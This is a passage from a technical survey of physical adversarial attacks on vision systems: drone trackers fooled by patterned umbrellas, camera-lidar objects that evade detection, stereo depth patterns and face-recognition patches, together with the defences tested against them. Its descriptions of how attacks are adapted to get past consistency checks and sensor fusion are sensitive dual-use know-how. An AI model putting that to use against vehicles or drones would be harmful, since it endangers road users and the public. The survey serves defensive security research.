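Adversarial training and certified defences might help, but Xie and colleagues know of none made for single-object trackers. Existing defences of these kinds mostly protect a label, whereas a tracker under attack may keep the right label while getting the position or size of the box wrong.

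### Comparing an object's movement with its class

PercepGuard, from *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023), checks a tracker's output without changing the tracker. It is designed for misclassification attacks, such as a pattern on the back of a car that makes the car behind it detect a person and brake on a motorway. Even if the pattern changes the label, the bounding box is still wide and moves like a car's, which doesn't fit the label "person".

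The program describes each box $b_i$ by the position of its centre, its height and its width. It feeds the boxes one by one to a small recurrent network, which keeps a running summary $g_i$ of the sequence:

$$g_i=R(b_i,\,g_{i-1}),\qquad c'=\text{the most likely class given } g_i .$$

If $c'$ differs from the detector's class, the program raises an alarm. The network never receives the pixels, so it doesn't matter whether the attacker used a sticker, a screen or a projector.

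Man and colleagues found that five frames were enough to notice an attack, which they give as 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. But their driving videos had five frames a second, so the five frames covered nearly a second of movement. The false alarm rate was 5%.

PercepGuard detected at least 99.6% of the static-patch attacks that had fooled the detector. An adaptive attacker also has to change the box's shape or movement. Man and colleagues therefore made a second version that receives the car's speed and its speed relative to the object. If the car is doing 40 miles per hour and a "person" stays at a constant distance ahead, the object is probably a vehicle. The table shows the share of successful misclassifications that each version detected under adaptive attack.

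| What the attacker controls | Boxes only, real videos | Boxes and speeds, simulated driving |
|---|---|---|
| A patch of 60 by 60 pixels in a 416 by 416 picture | 85.67% | 99.35% |
| More than half the picture | 42.35% | 96.91% |
| The patch and the car's speed sensor | | 85.26% |
| The patch, the speed sensor and the lidar | | 72.74% |

Man and colleagues say the speeds raised detection from about 86% to 99%. But they used different collections of video for the two columns and give no adaptive result for boxes alone in the simulator, so some of the gain may come from the simulated scenes. The lower rows are better evidence that speed matters, since detection fell by 14 points when the attacker could also falsify the speed sensor.

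They also drove a car behind a vehicle carrying a 40-inch screen, and in other runs used a projector. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. It missed two in which the attacker displayed pictures of people while both vehicles moved at 2 miles per hour, a plausible walking speed. It detected every adaptive patch, but these were only as large as the smallest patches in the digital tests, and it had detected 98.74% of those. The researchers estimate that a screen big enough for the largest patches in those tests would cost about $40,000. A printed sheet would be far cheaper, but it couldn't change from frame to frame as their digital attack did.

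To compare PercepGuard with their canary and woodpecker defence, Feng and colleagues made 147 sequences in which a car was mistaken for a pedestrian. PercepGuard's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks detected, was 0.781. A 99% detection rate with 5% false alarms would give about 0.97 on a test with equal numbers of attacked and clean sequences. The gap may partly reflect Feng and colleagues' set-up, because they were promoting a rival method and found the attacked sequences hard to make.

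PercepGuard cannot detect an attack that hides an object completely, because there is no track to check. It also accepts any movement that is plausible for the class. Muller and colleagues shifted vehicles' tracks 200 pixels sideways, roughly like a lane change, and PercepGuard detected none of these attacks.

### Comparing the tracker's box with the body

VOGUES is meant to fill that gap. Muller and colleagues reason that the tracker's box should contain a head and limbs if it is following a person, or wheels and bumpers if it is following a car. VOGUES checks this in five steps.

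1. A network crops each person or vehicle out of the picture.
2. A pose estimator, a network that locates body joints or vehicle parts, marks the key points of each one.
3. The program draws a box around each set of key points and measures its overlap with every tracked box. An overlap of at least half their combined area makes a possible match.
4. It looks for a pairing in which every tracked box has exactly one set of key points, and every set has one box. If there is no such pairing, it raises an alarm.
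5. If there is one, a recurrent network predicts how the key points should have moved since the earlier frames. A large difference also raises an alarm.

If an attack moves a pedestrian's track to the left, her key points stay where she is, outside the moved box. A hiding attack also leaves key points without a box. VOGUES isn't designed for appearing attacks, because a realistic picture of a person also has a head and limbs.

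In digital tests of static attacks, VOGUES detected 99.49% of those on pedestrians and all of those on vehicles. The pedestrian tests used still images, so they provide little evidence about the check on movement. In physical tests, it detected every attack on pedestrians and about 91% of those on vehicles. Its false alarm rate was 1.78% for driving and 2.98% for surveillance.

Muller and colleagues then attacked the tracker and the pose estimator together. An attacker who can change the picture without limit can always succeed, so they measured how strong the changes had to be. The changes had to be 49.9% stronger than those in a static attack, or 21.9% stronger without the fifth step. In 40 simulated driving videos, they also restricted the attacker to surfaces a projector could reach, and 85% of the attacks still succeeded.

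VOGUES did much better in the street, where it detected all the adaptive attacks that had fooled the tracker. The projector in these tests cost about $200 and was too weak to hide the key points completely. Muller and colleagues estimate that in daylight an attacker would need one costing about $375,000. That limit applies to projectors but not to adaptive attacks in general, because a printed pattern reflects daylight instead of competing with it.

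### Comparing the vehicle's motion with a forecast

*VisionGuard* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) checks the vehicle's motion instead of the camera images. It builds on the observation that a physical pattern rarely works at every distance and angle. As a car approaches an altered stop sign, the detector may lose the sign, find it and lose it again. The car then brakes and speeds up in a way that doesn't follow from its earlier motion.

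VisionGuard combines readings from satellite positioning and motion sensors to estimate how the car is moving. A statistical model called ARIMA then forecasts the next values from recent ones. If the actual motion departs from the forecast, VisionGuard issues a warning and keeps monitoring. It cancels the warning if the motion settles, or reports an attack once the total deviation exceeds a threshold.

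This check takes little computation. It works against hiding, appearing and misclassification attacks, and also on systems that combine cameras with lidar. Han and colleagues tested it against nine attacks in simulators and physical trials, and report a high detection rate with few false alarms.

The method depends on the attack's effect changing over time. If a pattern hides a stop sign during the whole approach, the car drives on at a constant speed, as it would on a road with no sign, so the method misses the attack. It can also raise a false alarm when a driver or an automatic system brakes hard for a real child, because that is a sudden change too. Han and colleagues assume that the attacker's object stays still and that the motion sensors are reliable, and they exclude screens and projectors from their threat model.

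### An umbrella designed to pass the checks

Xie and colleagues tested all three checks against FlyTrap. In the ordinary version, they optimised the umbrella only to shrink the tracker's box. In the version designed for consistency, they also optimised it to meet the check's requirements. To pass PercepGuard, the false box had to keep the proportions of a standing person. To pass VOGUES, the pattern also had to make a detector and a pose estimator agree with the tracker, and keep the pose the same from frame to frame.

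The table gives the average alarm rates over four trackers.

| Input | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
|---|---|---|
| Person without an umbrella | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Person with a plain umbrella | not reported | 66.3% |
| Ordinary FlyTrap | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| FlyTrap designed for consistency | 2.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard clearly failed here. After the redesign, its alarm rate was between 0% and 4.9% on every tracker, about the same as for ordinary tracking. However, it was not built for this attack. FlyTrap doesn't change the person's class, so even the 60.7% was a by-product of the odd shape or movement of the false boxes.

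Xie and colleagues also used the version that receives only boxes. A version that knew the drone's speed might notice a "person" who stays the same size while the drone flies towards him at 5 metres per second, since he would have to be running away. If the drone approached more slowly, he could be walking away, and the attack can control how much the box shrinks to give that impression.

The VOGUES result needs more caution because Xie and colleagues had to adapt the system from tracking many objects to tracking one, and to rebuild its movement check from the published description when the original network wasn't available. The adapted system had a 66.3% alarm rate for a plain umbrella, which would make it little use wherever people carry umbrellas. The umbrella hides the body, and VOGUES treats a missing body as a sign of attack.

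Xie and colleagues argue that a good check should tolerate plain umbrellas, since the tracker copes with them. The redesigned attack passed by that standard, with a lower alarm rate than the plain umbrella on three of the four trackers. But its alarm rate of 52.4% is still 14 times the rate for a person without an umbrella. On a dry day, an operator who treated every umbrella as suspicious would still get plenty of warning. A drone could also keep its distance whenever the target's body disappears from view, although anyone could then hold it off with an ordinary umbrella.

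There is much less evidence on VisionGuard. Xie and colleagues ran it in a flight simulator, with the drone and the person moving along a single line. They fitted the forecast to one attack-free flight and tested it on one attacked flight and one other attack-free flight, each about 13 seconds long. The attacked flight raised no alarm at any threshold they tried, even at thresholds where the attack-free flight did.

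Three short flights can't establish a detection rate, and Han and colleagues designed VisionGuard for a different setting from a drone following a person. The explanation is still convincing. VisionGuard checks for the jerky motion that appears when a detector loses and then finds an object, but a single-object tracker tends to give smooth output even when it is wrong.

Designing the attack to pass a consistency check did little to reduce its success rate. Xie and colleagues measured how often the tracker confidently drew a small enough box inside the umbrella, averaged over a range of thresholds. Across the four trackers, the average was 53.6% for the attack with no consistency requirement, 57.3% for the one designed to pass PercepGuard, and 48.0% for the one designed to pass VOGUES. Each of the latter two attacks was designed to pass only one check, and they report no test in which a pattern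 had to pass two checks at once.

### What happened with real drones

The three checks were tested on recorded video and in simulation. Xie and colleagues also tested the umbrellas on physical drones, but without running any of the checks.

In the first experiment, the attackers knew the tracking network. For safety, an experimenter carried the drone towards the umbrella until the box regained its original size, starting from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres. Every attempt ended within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, but some had also started within that range. The more telling result is that only the umbrellas optimised for a gradually approaching drone brought it within half a metre, and they did so every time on both trackers tested.

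In the second experiment, three commercial drones really flew, and the researchers didn't know their tracking networks. Each made ten flights.

| Drone | Starting distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 metres | Within 9 metres in 60% of flights, within 6 metres in 30%, no crashes |
| DJI Neo | About 2 metres | Crashed in 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 metres | Crashed in 80% |

Xie and colleagues suspect that the Mini 4 Pro avoided crashes because it checks the state of its tracking, which the two lighter drones may not do. They reported the vulnerability to the manufacturers before publishing.

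Only one of the umbrellas fooled the commercial drones. Its pattern resembled a standing person, and the researchers had not optimised it for a gradual approach or for consistency. In digital tests, patterns of this simpler kind succeeded 13.1% of the time on average against trackers they were not made for, compared with 4.0% for patterns optimised for a gradual approach. If further requirements also make a pattern more specific to one tracker, a consistency check could still be useful against attackers who can't examine the drone's software, because they would have to fool an unknown tracker and an unknown check with the same print. Xie and colleagues didn't test this.

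Other checks combine more kinds of evidence. Yu, Li and colleagues, in *PhySense*, consider several aspects of an object together to detect misclassification. Xie and colleagues list these as shape, texture, behaviour and interaction with other objects. They believe their method could imitate these too, but they didn't include PhySense in their experiments. *AD$^2$* (2026) describes a classifier trained to detect when images from overlapping cameras are inconsistent or when successive frames are. A drone with a single camera could use only the check on successive frames.

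### Sound instead of a pattern

A camera-based tracker can also fail without any misleading object in the scene. *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) attacks the gimbal, the motorised mount that keeps a drone's camera steady. Sound at the right frequency makes the gimbal's gyroscope register movement that isn't happening, and the motors turn the camera to compensate. The whole view shifts abruptly, which breaks the tracker's assumption of smooth movement, and the tracker may switch to another person nearby.

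In simulations with five trackers, the attack made the tracker switch targets in 75.0% of trials and lose the target in another 18.6%. In physical tests on a commercial drone, including some in flight, the attack succeeded 95.5% of the time overall. The main version is hard to carry out because the attacker has to attach a sound source and a motion sensor to the drone beforehand and place the second person close to the first.

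The three checks were not designed to detect this kind of switch. After it, the tracker follows a real pedestrian who moves like a pedestrian, so PercepGuard would have nothing to flag. The new target's head and limbs are inside the box, so VOGUES would find a match unless it detected the jump itself. VisionGuard might detect a sudden change of course, but a drone that turns gently towards someone a few metres away could stay close to the forecast path.

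## Does a second sensor or viewpoint stop the attack?

Checking a single camera's output over time mostly means comparing its pictures with one another, and an attacker who controls the scene can try to keep them consistent. A second sensor or viewpoint should be harder to fool. A lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses, so colours printed on cardboard hardly affect it. A thermal camera records heat rather than visible colour, and a camera across the road may not have the pattern in view.

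Suppose an attack fools each of two sensors 20% of the time. The chance that it fools both is

$$P(\text{both})=P(\text{camera})\times P(\text{lidar}\mid\text{camera}),$$

where the last term is the chance that the lidar fails when the camera has already failed. If the failures are independent, that chance is still 20%, and the attack fools both sensors only 4% of the time. But if one object causes both failures, the lidar might fail in 90% of the cases where the camera does, which gives 18%. An attacker who optimises the object against both sensors can also raise the 20% itself.

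### One object against camera and lidar

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, built an object that fools both cameras and lidar by its shape. Stickers fool cameras but leave lidar almost unaffected, because they change an object's colours and not its shape. Changing the shape affects both sensors, because it moves the points that the lidar measures and alters the shading and outline in the camera image.

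They started with a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and moved the corners of its surface mesh slightly. In simplified notation, they looked for the shape $S$ that solves

$$\min_{S}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[c_{\text{camera}}(t(S))+c_{\text{lidar}}(t(S))\big]+\lambda L_{\text{smooth}}(S),$$

where each $c$ is a network's confidence that the object is there, $t$ is a random shift or rotation, and the last term keeps the surface smooth enough to print. No corner could move more than 2 centimetres along any axis.

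The lidar software sorts its points into cells, and because a point is either inside a cell or outside it, this step has no useful gradient. Cao and colleagues replaced the step with a smooth approximation so that they could use gradients. With gradients, the attack on the cone succeeded in all 100 test scenes, compared with 9 for a search without gradients and 8 for random dents of similar size.

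The tests used networks from two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI, in four combinations of camera and lidar network. An attack counted as successful only if both networks missed the object, so no rule for combining their outputs could have detected it. The success rate was 100% for a cone and a bench and between 91% and 97% for a toy car. The attackers knew the networks, but toy cars made for one combination also worked on the others about 75% of the time.

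The physical evidence is more limited. Cao and colleagues printed a 75-centimetre cube and drove a car with a lidar around it. The lidar network detected the cube in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for a plain box of the same size. They tested camera and lidar together only in miniature, using an altered cone about one seventh of full size. The camera and lidar networks both missed it in 18 of 20 positions, while at least one detected an ordinary cone in 19 of 20. In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit the ordinary one.

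None of the defences Cao and colleagues tried came close to stopping the attack. Median smoothing, which replaces each value with the middle value of its neighbourhood, reduced the attack's success rate on the cone to 66% without affecting the detection of ordinary cones. Cao and colleagues did not adapt the attack to the smoothing, and they note that such filters are known to fail against adaptive attacks. Retraining the camera network with attacked images reduced the success rate on the bench to 69%, and a quick form of adversarial training reduced it only to 95%.

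They suggest adding cameras and lidars at other positions, or adding a radar, but tested neither. Radar would not remove the problem, since an object's shape also affects its radar reflection. Both driving systems used fixed rules to combine sensor data, so it is also unclear how well the attack works when a neural network does this.

### When the other sensor still works

An attack on one sensor can defeat a whole system that relies too heavily on that sensor. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five methods that combine a camera with a radar, two for detecting objects and three for estimating distance. They disturbed only one sensor at a time.

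Blurring or distorting the camera picture greatly reduced performance on both tasks, even at moderate strength, although the radar data were intact. Disturbing the radar had less effect, particularly on object detection. Zhou and colleagues explain that the networks depend mainly on the camera's detailed picture, while the sparse radar points pass through filters and often receive less weight. They didn't test patches or optimise the disturbances against the networks, but the results show that a working second sensor doesn't help if the system gives it too little influence.

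### Two cameras, one measurement

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side and works out distance from how far an object shifts between the two pictures. For lenses a distance $B$ apart with a focal length of $f$ pixels, a shift of $d$ pixels means a distance of

$$Z=\frac{fB}{d}.$$

To find $d$, the program has to match each detail in one picture with the same detail in the other. Regular stripes make this ambiguous because each stripe looks like its neighbours. Suppose $f$ is 1,000 pixels and the lenses are 0.3 metres apart, a spacing that *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes as common in self-driving cars. An object 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels. If its stripes repeat every 10 pixels, the program may match the wrong stripe and find a shift of 20 or 40 pixels. It would then place the object at 15 or 7.5 metres.

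The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), which announces a study due in November, reports that a team led by Sara Rampazzi found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and neural networks. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The system behind it judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger braking. A small pattern can cause this error, and so can an ordinary striped fence, without any attacker.

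The team also developed two countermeasures. For conventional algorithms, they changed the software to detect repeated patterns and avoid wrong matches. For neural networks, they changed the models to respond differently to such patterns. They tested the approach in simulation and on a real vehicle, but the announcement gives no success rates for the attacks or the countermeasures, and mentions no attack designed to get past the countermeasures.

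Earlier work supports the basic finding. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that repeated textures worked poorly as physical patches, but that adding regular gaps between them produced striped patches that fooled two stereo networks and a commercial depth camera, the Intel RealSense. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a pattern that covers a whole object and makes the object blend into the background in the depth estimate. Its tests included real stereo cameras.

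The two lenses of a stereo camera provide little redundancy because the system needs both to make a single depth measurement. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), a scratch on one lens of a commercial stereo camera produced a false surface about 2 metres away, when the real one was 21 metres away. The clean lens could not correct the error. The attack requires access to the camera, but it shows why engineers should count a stereo pair as one sensor when they estimate the chance that sensors will fail together.

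### Moving to get a better view

A system can also collect more evidence by moving its camera. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Active Defense* (EAD), use two networks that take turns. The first combines the new picture $o_t$ with a summary $b_{t-1}$ of the earlier ones and gives an answer $\hat{y}_t$. The second uses the updated summary to choose the next camera movement $a_t$:

$$(\hat{y}_t,\,b_t)=f(o_t,\,b_{t-1}),\qquad a_t\sim\pi(b_t).$$

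The training favours movements that make the next picture as informative as possible about the right answer. For face recognition, the system answers after four pictures. Wu and colleagues trained it with patches of random noise instead of real attack patterns, so that it would not learn to recognise one kind of attack.

The test used 100 pairs of faces, with three-dimensional reconstructions of photographs and patches covering 8% of the picture. The table gives the success rates of adaptive attacks. It uses versions of SAC and PatchZero trained on attack patches, and each EAD figure is the highest from four adaptive attacks.

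| Defence | Clean accuracy | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Local Gradients Smoothing | 83.5% | 78.9% | 38.4% |
| SAC | 80.6% | 85.0% | 51.7% |
| PatchZero | 85.9% | 69.4% | 61.0% |
| Training on occluded images | 79.6% | 95.5% | 89.9% |
| EAD | 90.5% | 22.1% | 9.4% |

Extra views explain only part of the result. When an ordinary network combined several randomly chosen views, simple impersonation attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. But Face3DAdv, an attack from *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022) that optimises the pattern for many viewing angles, still succeeded 77% of the time. Training a network to combine the views reduced this to 31%. Letting the second network choose the views brought it down to 11%, and adding the noise patches to the training brought it down to 7%.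 A second view is therefore an easy defence only against patterns made for one angle.

One of the adaptive results suggests that the attacks on EAD were weaker than they could have been. The most effective dodging attack, which averaged over random movements and ignored how the system chooses them, succeeded 22.1% of the time. An attack that followed the exact gradients through all four steps succeeded only 15.8% of the time, although it used more knowledge of the defence. Wu and colleagues suggest that the gradients may have vanished or grown out of control, which is one of the causes of obfuscated gradients described earlier. Increasing the patch from 8% to 12% of the picture also raised Face3DAdv's success rate at dodging from 13.7% to 34.8%.

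All these tests were run in simulation. A camera fixed above a door cannot move around a visitor's face, although the system could ask the visitor to turn their head. The reported computing time of 11.5 milliseconds does not include physical movement. EAD helped less in a driving simulator with patches on billboards, where the strongest of three attacks lowered the detector's mean AP from 46.6% to 30.6% and EAD raised it to 39.4%.

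In *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), some of whom also developed EAD, point out that EAD considers only the next step and often returns to views it has already had. It also has to learn in a simulator that provides gradients, which the real world doesn't. Their new version learns by trial and error and plans several steps ahead. They report that it reduces attack success by 95% across a range of tasks.

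### Liveness checks for faces

Many face-recognition systems include a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. *Face Flashing* (2018) describes the attacks these checks are meant to stop, including printed photographs, videos, silicone masks and sculptures. Some checks measure depth, because a forged face is usually flatter than a real one. An infrared camera can also detect a photograph or screen that reflects infrared light differently from skin.

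A person wearing patterned glasses passes this kind of test because the face behind the glasses is real. It has the right depth, and it blinks and moves when asked. *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* reports a test of its attack images on a commercial liveness service. The paper explains that a pattern on the surface of the face hardly changes the depth map, which helps the attack to pass. This is some evidence that worn patterns get past liveness checks, but it concerns one service and doesn't establish how often they would get past others.

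Infrared light can also be part of the attack. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) lists infrared light and lasers as one of three main kinds of attack, alongside worn disguises and projected visible light. In *Invisible Mask* (2018), the attacker wears a cap with three infrared lights under its peak. The lights cast dots on his face that people can't see but the camera records, and the recognition network misidentifies him as someone else. The face is again a real one, though a check for unusual infrared light might detect the dots.

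Depth and infrared images would probably offer more protection if the system also used them to identify the person. A liveness check tests only whether a real face is present, so someone wearing the glasses can pass it. If a second recognition network compared the shape of the face with a stored scan, the attacker would have to fool that network separately, and printed colours would be of little help.

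### What to do when the sources disagree

When two sensors disagree about whether there is an obstacle, the system needs a rule for deciding. The best rule depends on whether the attacker wants to hide a real obstacle or create a false one. Suppose either attack fools each sensor independently 20% of the time.

| Rule for reporting an obstacle | Real obstacle missed | False obstacle reported |
|---|---|---|
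| One of two sensors is enough | 4% | 36% |
| Both of two sensors must agree | 36% | 4% |
| Two of three sensors must agree | 10.4% | 10.4% |

With two sensors, protecting against one kind of attack makes the other kind easier. A third sensor makes protection against both kinds more even, but only if it also fails independently of the other sensors. The altered cone of Cao and colleagues would defeat all of these rules if every sensor missed it, and the system would detect no disagreement between the sensors.

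Trusting the more confident sensor is a poor way to resolve a disagreement between sensors, because a successful attack can make a network very confident, as the toaster sticker did. Zhou and colleagues recommend that a system estimate how reliable each sensor currently is, compare the sensors' outputs, and adjust their weights accordingly. They also recommend a safe way to continue if one sensor becomes badly degraded. They propose these measures in response to their findings, but have not shown that the measures withstand an adaptive attack.

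Missing an obstacle is usually worse than stopping unnecessarily, so a car should slow down even if only one sensor detects an obstacle. Braking hard is riskier because the vehicle behind may not stop in time, and an attacker can trigger hard braking with a projected pattern. If the obstacle is still far away, the car can slow gently while it collects more views.

The second sensor also has to measure something relevant to the decision the system is making. Lidar can detect a flat board beside the road, but it usually can't distinguish the word "stop" from a speed limit. Lidar could help expose a picture of a pedestrian on the back of a van, because the van has the wrong shape, but it would do little against stickers that change the meaning of a real sign.

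## Do results on image files carry over to printed objects and whole vehicles?

Most of the scores in the previous sections come from patterns that researchers pasted into image files. An attacker who wants to fool a car has to print the pattern and put it up in the street, where it has to work through the car's camera, recognition network and driving software. The attack can lose some of its effect at each step, and a defence may not perform as it did on image files.

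### What happens between the file and the camera

Printing loses some of the pattern's colours and fine detail. Sunlight, shade or a street lamp then changes the brightness and colour of the print, and glossy paper can reflect the sky.

A patch looks smaller in the image as it gets farther from the camera. If the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, a patch 25 centimetres wide covers 50 pixels at 5 metres and only 12.5 at 20 metres, so a pattern designed at 300 pixels across loses most of its detail. Turning the patch 60 degrees away from the camera also halves its apparent width. Movement blurs the pattern too. Someone walking across the view at 1.5 metres per second moves 3 centimetres during a 1/50-second exposure, which smears any detail smaller than that.

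The camera then processes the picture. A typical sensor measures only red, green or blue at each point, and software estimates the other two colours, corrects for the colour of the light, reduces noise, sharpens edges and often compresses the result. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual ways to prepare an attack for physical conditions, which are expectation over transformation (EOT) and penalties for unprintable colours and abrupt changes. These help only if the simulated changes resemble the real ones.

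Differences between an image file and its print can make a defence look better or worse than it is. If the print comes out badly, the attack fails with or without the defence, but the defence appears to have stopped it. A physical test therefore also needs to test the undefended system on the same print.

Tests with pasted patches can also mislead, because the patches have perfectly sharp edges, cast no shadow and may not match the light in the scene. A network trained on such examples to find patches might rely on these signs and miss a printed patch that lacks them. Defences can also rank differently on printed patches, as in the printed trial by Zheng and colleagues, where PAD no longer ranked near the top.

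### Photographs, renderings and reconstructed scenes

Several test methods fall between pasting a patch into an image file and driving a real car past a printed one. *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) collected photographs of printed patches. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) rendered patches onto photographs of real traffic signs. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) built three-dimensional models of real places and attached patches to objects in them. Driving simulators use an artificial world, in which a simulated car can react to its detector's output.

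| Method | What the tester can vary | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Photographed patches (APRICOT) | Nothing, once the photographs exist | New attacks, hiding attacks and the system's reaction |
| Rendering onto real signs (REAP) | The pattern, its size and its place on the sign | Printing faults, motion blur and the system's reaction |
| Driving simulator | Route, speed, weather and the car's software | Much of the detail and variety of real scenes |
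| Reconstructed scenes (AdvScene) | Viewpoint, distance and zoom in a real place | Changing light, blur, printing faults and the system's reaction |
| Real cars | The signs, the patterns and, within safe limits, the speed | The inside of the system, and large numbers of runs |

For the APRICOT dataset, Braunegg and colleagues made 60 patches, each designed to make one of three detectors report an object that wasn't there, such as an apple or a person. Twenty volunteers used their phones to take 1,011 photos of the printed patches in public places, indoors and outdoors. The table shows how often each detector responded to the patches made for it.

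| Detector | Chosen object, pasted | Chosen object, photographed | Any false object, pasted | Any false object, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

For Faster R-CNN, the fall from 50% to 17% comes from the smaller size of the patches in the photographs rather than from printing and photography. The pasted patches covered 5% to 25% of the picture, while the photographed ones generally covered about 2%. Among patches that covered less than 10% of the picture, the chosen object appeared in 7% of the pasted cases and 15% of the photographed ones. The larger photographed patches also did better than pasted ones, though there were only 11 of them. RetinaNet's photographed patches, however, did worse than its pasted ones at every size.

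Braunegg and colleagues also trained a network to find patches, using only images with patches pasted in. It reached an AP@0.5 of 94.3% on the real photographs, so in this case the training carried over well. A version trained on squares and discs of random noise scored 93.6%, which suggests that both networks had probably learned to find flat, colourful shapes rather than anything specific to attacks. The researchers expect that an attacker who knew the network, or who used more natural colours and textures, could evade it.

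*Segment and Complete* (2021), which introduced the SAC defence, later added pixel-level masks to these photographs so that researchers could test patch removal on them. The patches date from 2019 and cannot be adapted to a defence, so any defence's score on APRICOT is a static result.

**REAP.** Hingun and colleagues prepared 14,651 signs in 8,433 street photographs. For each sign, their program uses the outline to work out how a flat patch would look from the camera's position. It then adjusts the patch $P$ to the light in the scene,

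$$P'=\alpha P+\beta,$$

where $\alpha$ changes the contrast and $\beta$ the brightness. The program estimates both by comparing the sign in the photograph with a standard picture of the same sign. Gradients pass through both steps, so a tester can optimise new patches, including adaptive ones.

The researchers checked the rendering by photographing 44 real signs or scenes with and without a printed patch. The corners of the rendered patch were typically about one pixel from their true positions. Nguyen and colleagues therefore wrongly write that nobody compared these renderings with real images, though 44 pairs is a small sample.

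The next table gives the attack success rate (ASR) against two versions of Faster R-CNN, one of them adversarially trained on patches. An attack succeeded if the detector missed or misread a sign it had read correctly without the patch. "Synthetic" means the researchers pasted a standard drawing of the sign onto a street photograph.

| Patch on the sign | Ordinary, synthetic | Ordinary, REAP | Trained, synthetic | Trained, REAP |
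|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 inches | 73.1% | 39.2% | 43.9% | 5.1% |
| 10 by 20 inches | 88.3% | 56.1% | 77.3% | 23.5% |
| Two of 10 by 20 inches | 99.6% | 82.0% | 98.8% | 53.6% |

The synthetic test overstated the attack and understated the defence. With the smallest patch, training cut the attack's success rate by two fifths on synthetic signs and by seven eighths on REAP. Much of the difference comes from lighting. When Hingun and colleagues left out the lighting step, the attack's success rate rose by 14 percentage points on the detector Faster R-CNN and by 23 on YOLOF.

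They conclude that patches on signs are less dangerous than people had believed, and that adversarial training may be enough to stop them. This conclusion holds best for the smallest patch. Two large patches, about the size used in earlier attack papers, still beat the adversarially trained detector on more than half of the signs. The attack was also fairly weak, because each patch had to work on a whole group of signs and was optimised on only 50 images from that group. When each sign had its own patch, the smallest patch's success rate against the trained detector rose from 5.1% to 16.0%.

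Another trained detector, DINO, missed 6.1% of clean signs but only 1.1% of signs with a small patch. Hingun and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to the training patches. It may have learned to treat a patch as evidence of a sign, which would not help against a patch on a blank board.

In AdvScene, Yuan and Zhang photograph a place from many positions and rebuild it as a 3D model made of small, semi-transparent coloured blobs, a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting. They optimise a patch for one viewpoint, fix it to an object's surface in the model, and render the scene from 2,457 other views.

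They checked this against real prints on seven objects, including a stop sign and a laptop, with about 305 photographs per scene. For comparison, they warped a flat patch to fit each view and pasted it in. The table shows how often a classifier gave the attacker's chosen label at some of their combinations of distance and viewing angle.

| Camera position | Real print | Pasted patch | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|
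| Under 1 metre, within 15° of head-on | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 metre, more than 45° from head-on | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1 to 3 metres, within 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| Over 3 metres, within 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| All positions | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

Pasting made the attack look too weak from the front and far too strong from the side. AdvScene was much more accurate at short range but overstated the attack's strength beyond 3 metres. Yuan and Zhang report 99.3% agreement with the real prints, but that figure compares only the overall success rates, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. Averaged over all eight combinations of distance and angle, agreement is about 94% for AdvScene and 81% for pasting.

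Yuan and Zhang then tested patches in 59 scenes built around single objects and 28 street scenes with traffic signs. Patches that worked from their original viewpoint often failed once the camera moved, and those made without EOT hardly worked from any other viewpoint. Penalties for unprintable colours and abrupt changes made little difference, but they are meant to counter printing faults and blur, which the renderings leave out, so attackers may still need them for real prints. The street results are also less certain, because a car usually has to read a sign from more than 3 metres away, where the check against real prints was weakest.

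### Does a missed sign make the car drive through it?

All of these tests measure only the recognition network's output. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) also studied how recognition errors affect the car's behaviour. They printed stop signs with published attack patterns, filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and measured the share of frames in which each detector found the sign at each distance.

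They then ran a driving simulator that gave the software the sign's true position, and removed detections at random to match the measured miss rates. If the detector had missed the sign in 60% of frames at some distance, they removed 60% of the detections at that distance. The rest of the driving software consisted of a tracker, a route planner from Baidu Apollo, and ordinary speed and steering controllers. Each test had ten runs at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour.

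None of the five combinations of attack and detector made the car run the stop sign at any speed at which it stopped properly for an unaltered sign. But the most successful attack had an average success rate of 71.2% against the detector alone.

Part of the explanation is that the car needs to notice the sign only before it is too late to brake. At speed $v$ and deceleration $a$, the braking distance is

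$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

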